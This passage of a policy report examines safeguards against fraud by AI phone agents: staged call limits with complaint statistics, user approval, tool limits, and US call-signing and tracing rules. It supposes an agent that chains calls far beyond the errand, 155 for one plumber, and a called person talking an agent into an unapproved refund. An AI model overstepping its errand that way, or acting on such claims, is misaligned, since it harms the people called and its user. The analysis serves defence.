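ViciAgent tells customers that "we do not act as your compliance officer". Voximplant requires its customers to moderate their own users and can suspend customers who don't. Such terms guide honest businesses and give a platform grounds to close an account, but they do little to deter fraudsters, who are willing to break a contract.

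Contracts can also divide responsibility for a call. Vapi's *Terms of Service* describe the company as a control layer that passes customers' content to separate providers of transcription, language models and voices, each with its own terms. One call may therefore fall under several companies' rules without any one company checking the whole call.

### One errand for one person

A business running a campaign supplies a call list and lets the agent work through it. A personal assistant usually makes one call for its user, who can approve the call first and sometimes follow it live.

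CALL-E, a service that lets other AI agents make phone calls, dials only after the user approves the exact plan for that call, according to a company press release in LiveNews.co.nz's *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone* (2026). Hai Call also waits for approval, and its staff approve new accounts by hand, as Foroudian (2026) reports in *Hai AI phone call assistant*. Bland's plan works with Meta's Muse, where a user can instead approve a whole task or future actions, so one approval may cover calls that the user hasn't thought about yet.

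Approval protects the user from an agent that has misunderstood the errand, but it doesn't protect the called person from a dishonest user. The user also can't anticipate everything that might come up on the call. If a restaurant has no table at seven and asks for a $50 deposit to hold one at nine, the agent should check with the user. Users of Google's Call for Me can follow a live transcript to judge when to take over (Oberoi 2026, *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like*), but this helps only if they are watching.

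The user should also know who will make the call. *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse* (Paul, 2026) reports that Meta tested human callers for Muse and found they could complete 95 to 98 per cent of calls, more than its AI could. Meta withdrew the test after employees objected, and an executive admitted that starting it without proper disclosure was "a miss".

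Some companies restrict whom an assistant may call. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* that Muse calls only US businesses, while Grok Bot can also call individuals who have consented. A businesses-only rule keeps the agent from calling private individuals at home, but it doesn't protect the staff who answer a company's phone, which is the role ViKing's participants played.

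Limits on each user don't cap the total number of calls a business receives. If 500 people have their assistants call a toy shop to ask whether it has a popular doll, and each call takes two minutes, the shop spends almost 17 hours on the phone. A platform can prevent this by capping calls to the same number across all its users, or by sharing the answer from one recent call with other users who ask the same question.

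### A new account that wants 20,000 calls

Suppose a new customer wants to make 20,000 three-minute calls in one day. Spread over ten hours, the calls would keep an average of 100 lines busy. GPT-Live's voice layer would cost $3,000. If the customer is a fraudster who takes $1,000 from one in every 1,000 people called, they would take $20,000 from 20 victims.

A platform could instead raise the account's limit in stages and wait overnight for complaints before each increase. In this invented example, one in 100 people who receive a fraudulent call complains, compared with one in 2,000 who receive an honest call.

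| Stage | Calls allowed | Complaints that stop the account | Chance of stopping the fraudster | Chance of stopping an honest business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 200 | 2 | 59% | 0.5% |
| Day 2 | 1,000 | 4 | 99% | 0.2% |
| Day 3 | 5,000 | 10 | Almost 100% | Under 0.1% |
| Day 4 | 20,000, after human review | – | – | – |

Each percentage applies to an account that has reached that stage. If a stage allows *n* calls and a share *q* of people complain, the platform expects *nq* complaints, and the chance of at least *k* is roughly

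1 − e<sup>−*nq*</sup> (1 + *nq* + … + (*nq*)<sup>*k*−1</sup> / (*k* − 1)!).

On day 1 the fraudster's calls produce an average of two complaints, so the chance of two or more is 1 − e<sup>−2</sup>(1 + 2), or 59 per cent.

On average, the fraudster makes about 630 calls before the platform stops the account, which reduces the expected number of victims from 20 to 0.6. Even if nobody complains, the account can make only 6,200 calls before a person reviews it, and about six people would be defrauded.

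The thresholds depend heavily on people complaining. If only one person in 1,000 complained about the fraudulent calls, the account would have a 93 per cent chance of reaching the review without being stopped. Many people won't know which platform placed the call, so a platform should offer a way to report it during the call. It can also count opt-outs, early hang-ups and alarms from a scam detector, which don't require anyone to file a complaint.

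A fraudster can also open more accounts. At 630 calls per account, each account brings in about $630 and costs about $95 in voice charges. The fraud stays profitable if opening a new account, including false documents and a new phone number, costs less than roughly $500. Platforms that use staged limits therefore also need identity checks that make accounts expensive to replace, and a way to detect when several accounts share a payment card or script.

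Caps do much less against a fraud aimed at one person. The expected loss is

*npv*,

where *n* is the number of calls, *p* the chance that a call succeeds and *v* the amount stolen. Reducing the mass fraudster's calls from 20,000 to 200 cuts the expected loss from $20,000 to $200. But a criminal who has studied one company's accountant might have a 5 per cent chance of obtaining $1 million. That is an expected loss of $50,000 from a single call, which no useful cap would prevent. It would also pass through Bland's limit of one call at a time. To stop it, the platform has to question the customer's identity, the script or the voice before the phone rings.

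### What the agent may do during a call

An agent's tools determine how much damage a bad call can do. If an appointment agent can only read a diary and move a booking, a bad call may waste someone's afternoon. If it can also take payments, a mistake or a lie costs money. A practice that needs a deposit could have the agent ask patients to pay through the practice's usual website, which also avoids getting them used to reading out card numbers to unexpected callers.

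Google's Gemini can't complete financial transactions or share health information during a call, so the user has to step in, according to *Pixel 11 Owners Get Gemini Business Calling* (Chen, 2026). OpenAI says that Presence, its service for building business agents, takes "approved actions" and passes cases to people when needed. OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT's agent features make the user responsible for oversight and for any purchases, including mistaken ones. A spending limit would prevent some of those mistakes.

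The called person may also try to misuse the tools. Someone could tell a shop's delivery agent that the manager has agreed to a refund, and the agent might believe it, so a separate program should check the amount and the recipient before any money moves. OpenAI tells developers to treat the caller details that arrive with an incoming call as untrusted, so when someone calls the agent back, a patient's number on the display isn't enough to justify changing the patient's records.

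An agent that is allowed to place further calls needs a separate limit on how many it can make. Suppose a user asks an agent to find one plumber. The agent calls five firms, each firm it calls suggests two others, and the agent follows every suggestion. After five rounds of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 calls, it has made 155. A limit of eight calls per errand would prevent this, provided the agent can't raise the limit itself.

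### The cost to small callers

These limits also burden honest customers. If a burst pipe forces Elm Street Dental to cancel 600 appointments on its first day with a platform, a limit of 200 calls leaves the staff to call the other 400 patients themselves, which takes 20 hours at three minutes per call. A clinic that makes short, efficient reminder calls could also break Twilio's rule against a low average call length.

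Reviews cost small callers more per call. If a review takes an hour of staff time and costs $50, it adds 25 cents to each of 200 calls but only 0.025 cents to each of 200,000. A platform that passes on the cost will drive away small practices before large telemarketers.

The complaint thresholds in the example would stop about seven honest businesses in every 1,000. If one new account in 100 belonged to a fraudster, the platform would stop about ten fraudsters for every seven honest businesses. A rival could also get a new business stopped on its first day by arranging two false complaints. When an account reaches a threshold, the platform should therefore pause it until a person has looked at the calls, preferably within hours.

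A platform can also use a small business's existing call records. If the dental practice receives its calls through the same platform, those records show which patients have phoned it before. The platform could let the practice call those numbers about cancelled appointments from the first day, while keeping the lower limit for everyone else.

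## Identifying who is behind a call in the telephone network

If one calling platform rejects a fraudster, they can try another, or connect an open-weight model to a phone line without a platform. Either way, the call has to go through a telephone company, which can check who its customer is, vouch for the number the customer displays, and keep records that help investigators trace the call.

### How telephone companies sign a call

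Spoofing means displaying a number other than the one the call comes from. It can be legitimate, as when a business shows its main number on every call, but fraudsters use it to pose as banks. STIR/SHAKEN is the system by which US telephone companies sign calls to vouch for the caller's number. When Elm Street Dental's agent calls a patient, it works in five steps:

1. The practice's telephone company, the originating company, checks what it knows about the practice and its number.
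2. It creates a short digital record containing its own name, the caller's number and a level of confidence (A, B or C), and signs the record with a secret key.
3. The record travels with the call through any intermediate companies, along with the location of a matching public key.
4. The patient's telephone company uses the public key to confirm who signed the record and that nobody has altered it.
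5. That company can then use the level, together with other data, when it decides whether to block or label the call.

| Level | What the signing company vouches for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and has verified the customer's right to the number | The company itself gave Elm Street its number |
| B | It knows the customer but has not verified the right to the number | Elm Street got its number from a different company |
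| C | Neither | The call came from abroad, and the company only passed it into the US network |

A valid signature doesn't show whether the voice is artificial or whether the caller is honest. A fraudster who rents a number under a plausible business name can get an A rating, and so can an AI agent. In October 2025, the FCC acknowledged that for people receiving calls, authentication "often does not let them know who is calling". It proposed requiring telephone companies that show people a call's A rating to also show them the caller's verified identity.

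### Tracing a call back

If the patient reports a suspicious call, investigators start with the patient's telephone company, whose records show which company handed it the call. They ask that company where it got the call, and continue until they reach the originating company, which can name its customer. In the United States, a private body called the Industry Traceback Group traces calls this way under FCC oversight. Telephone companies must commit to answering its requests within 24 hours, as the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) explains.

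If five companies carried the call and each takes a day to answer, the search lasts five days, during which the fraudster can keep calling. A signature can shorten the search because it identifies the company that signed the call.

Calls are harder to trace when phone service is resold. The originating company may know only the reseller it sold to, which may have sold the service to a second reseller, so investigators depend on each company's records. *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (Carr, 2026) reports that most of the FCC's robocall investigations had involved resold numbers.

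A call also loses its signature if it crosses an older segment of the network that isn't internet-based. According to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, only 44.4 per cent of calls still had a signature when they arrived, and the company attributes the low share to these older segments. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence of fraud, though the FCC is concerned that some companies route calls over older networks to remove the signature.

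Calls from abroad are often the hardest to trace. Foreign telephone companies don't have to sign calls, and the US gateway company that lets a call in may know only the foreign company that sent it. The FCC believes that some foreign companies rent a server or open a nominal office in the United States to pass as American and avoid scrutiny.

Even a successful trace achieves little if nobody acts on it. The National Consumer Law Center told the FCC about a company that repeated traces had identified as a source of scam calls. Other companies knew about the traces but kept carrying its calls.

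### Has signing reduced illegal calls?

The FCC's measures have reduced some kinds of spoofing but have not stopped scam calls, especially those from overseas or through resold numbers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Weighs Efforts to Address Robocalls as Industry Pushes Back* (2026). The figures companies have given the FCC mostly describe the signatures on illegal calls, not changes in the number of those calls, so they can't show how large the reduction was.

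An A attestation is a poor sign that a call is legal. Numeracle, a company that verifies callers' identities, reported that 48 per cent of illegal calls had an A. How much an A lowers the chance that a call is illegal also depends on how many lawful calls have one. If 80 per cent do, and one call in 100 is illegal, an A lowers that chance only from 1 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

Some of these ratings may be correct, because a criminal who has properly rented a number qualifies for an A. The American Bankers Association analysed 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B. This is better evidence of error, but some of those ratings may also have been correct, because a B doesn't confirm the caller's right to use the number.

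The clearest evidence of wrong ratings comes from invalid numbers. Nobody has the right to use these numbers, so an A rating for a call from one is always wrong. According to Transaction Network Services, which supplies call data to the industry, certain large telephone companies gave an A to about 8 per cent of their calls from invalid numbers in the first half of 2025, and smaller companies gave an A to 57 per cent of theirs.

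The FCC blames dishonest companies and vague standards, which let each company decide what counts as evidence that a customer has the right to use a number. Lingo, which carried the New Hampshire robocall, had relied on a general assurance from its customer. Under the FCC's proposal, such an assurance would not be sufficient evidence.

Enforcement has been weak too. A company needs a token from the system's administrator before it can get the certificates used for signing. The industry's Governance Authority, which sets the rules for tokens, told the FCC that on its own initiative it had permanently revoked tokens only for unpaid fees or missing revenue data. It also acts when the FCC does, and it reports that FCC orders led to the removal and addition of many companies in 2025 (STI-GA, 2026).

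### The FCC's proposals

In 2026, the FCC proposed changes at several points along a call's path. It appears not to have adopted final rules on the first four measures in the table.

| Month | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| March | Restrict the resale of phone numbers, possibly to one level | Proposed |
| April | Check customers' identities before service, with penalties per call | Proposed; comments closed in July |
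| May | Vet the companies that pass calls on, and tighten signing | Proposed |
| July | Tighten the robocall database | Proposed |
| November | Bar three Chinese companies from direct access to US numbers | Adopted on 19 November |

Originating companies can currently choose how they check their customers. In April, the FCC sought comment on requiring them to collect every new or renewing customer's name, physical address, government identification number and a second phone number. High-volume customers would also have to state the purpose of their calls and the internet address the calls will come from. Companies would keep the records for four years after the customer leaves, so they are still available while the FCC can bring a case.

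The FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026) bases its customer checks on the rules banks follow to prevent money laundering. Warning signs would include a virtual office, a newly created website and payment in cryptocurrency. An honest start-up may well have the first two, so these signs justify a closer look rather than an automatic refusal. A fraudster with stolen documents could still pass the checks, but investigators would at least have an account, an address and a payment to trace.

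The May proposal concerns telephone companies that accept calls from other companies. ZipDX, a telecommunications company, found that 25 carriers accounted for 80 per cent of the illegal calls it analysed, and 45 for 90 per cent. Cutting off a few dozen of the nearly 11,000 companies registered to handle calls in April 2026 could therefore greatly reduce illegal calls, at least until their customers found other carriers.

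Each company would have to collect information about the companies that send it calls, review their compliance, verify what they say, monitor their traffic and respond to problems. The FCC would extend the current duty, which covers only high volumes of illegal traffic, to all illegal calls. It would also require companies to block unsigned internet calls at every point on the path, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The vetting rules would take effect at least 12 months after the FCC published the final version.

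The July proposal would tighten the rules for the Robocall Mitigation Database, in which telephone companies describe how they prevent illegal calls. Other companies are allowed to accept calls only from those listed, so removal cuts a company off from the US network. But a listing doesn't prove that a company signs its calls. In July, companies claimed full or partial use of STIR/SHAKEN in 6,689 filings, although only 2,143 companies were authorised to sign. Some related companies may share a signing token, and the FCC asked whether this happens and whether the rules allow it.

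A robocaller with access to many phone numbers can replace each one when people start to block it. In December, the FCC (2025) ordered internet telephone companies that already get numbers directly to meet the same certification rules as new applicants. The March proposal would extend certification to resellers. In November, the FCC voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access, as Mack reported in *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers* (2026). The ban's effect on robocalls will depend partly on whether these companies' customers can get US numbers through resellers instead.

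### Objections from industry

INCOMPAS (2026), a trade association of telecommunications companies, supports basic identity checks and closer scrutiny of risky customers. It opposes mandatory collection of internet addresses, routine repeat checks, and the $2,500-per-call penalty as currently proposed. The objection to collecting internet addresses is persuasive for AI callers, because the address may belong to the platform's cloud servers and not identify the business that ordered the calls.

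A telephone company that earned five cents per call from a fraudster who made 20,000 calls would receive $1,000 and risk a penalty of $50 million. That risk might lead even a careful company to refuse small or unusual customers. A company set up to carry scam calls might close before paying the penalty.

The International Center for Law & Economics argues that collecting sensitive data from every customer would leave consumers worse off. It also argues that rigid rules are unnecessary because illegal calls earn telephone companies almost nothing. Under current payment arrangements, companies generally don't charge each other for delivering calls, so the argument about earnings is stronger for the company that delivers a call than for the one that sells the line, which can still charge its customer. Numeracle told the FCC that originating companies earn money based on the volume of traffic,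 not its integrity.

The FCC also asked whether a company that uses effective AI to screen customers should get a safe harbour, meaning protection from penalties if illegal calls still get through. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes to Clarify and Expand Know-Your-Customer Obligations for Voice Providers* (2026) recommends protecting companies that apply reasonable checks in good faith. Such protection could encourage companies to invest in better screening, and might reduce the number of identity documents they have to store.

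It is hard to decide what counts as effective. If a screening program rejects 90 per cent of fraudulent applications and its errors are independent, a fraudster who applies to ten companies has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one account (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>). A safe harbour should therefore also require companies to monitor calls after accepting a customer and to act quickly on traces. Otherwise, a company could qualify by buying a screening program and then ignore complaints.

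### Do these duties reach calling platforms?

The duties apply to "voice service providers", and a company can be one without owning any network equipment. In July, the FCC said it believed the term already includes dialling platforms, cloud services and call centres, if they provide voice communications to end users with US phone numbers. Some platforms may not realise this. In 2023, Numeracle gave the example of a company that sells management software to medical offices and adds automated appointment reminders. Numeracle said the company probably wouldn't consider itself a voice service provider, and that the law was unclear.

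A platform that buys lines wholesale and sells Elm Street Dental a number along with its voice agent is very likely covered. It would have to register in the database and take steps to keep illegal calls off its service. Under the May proposal, it would also choose the level of confidence for the practice's calls, even if the wholesale company signed them. That makes sense because the platform knows the practice and the wholesale company may not.

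The platform's position is less certain if the practice connects its own telephone provider, because the provider can check the practice directly and the platform supplies only the software that runs the calls. The FCC's interpretation depends partly on whether a service gives customers the ability to use phone numbers, an ability the practice already had. But the FCC also reads "enables" broadly, and software that places a call arguably enables it. OpenAI's direct calls raise the same question, because the developer supplies the login for a telephone provider.

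A practice might instead keep its existing number but make calls over the platform's line. The company that signs those calls didn't issue the number, so it may be able to give them only a B. A *delegate certificate*, a digital certificate from the company that issued the number showing who may use it, could solve this. The signing company checks it before giving an A. The FCC proposes to accept these certificates from resellers and is asking whether ordinary businesses should be able to use them too.

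Even if a platform checks the practice's account, the practice's telephone company might still have to do its own check. In April, the FCC declined to let companies rely on identity checks that others had performed, because this could create a loophole. It also asked whether telephone companies should collect more information from customers who use dialling platforms with weak checks. Such a rule could help even where the platform isn't covered, because the telephone company would have to collect the information that the platform had not.
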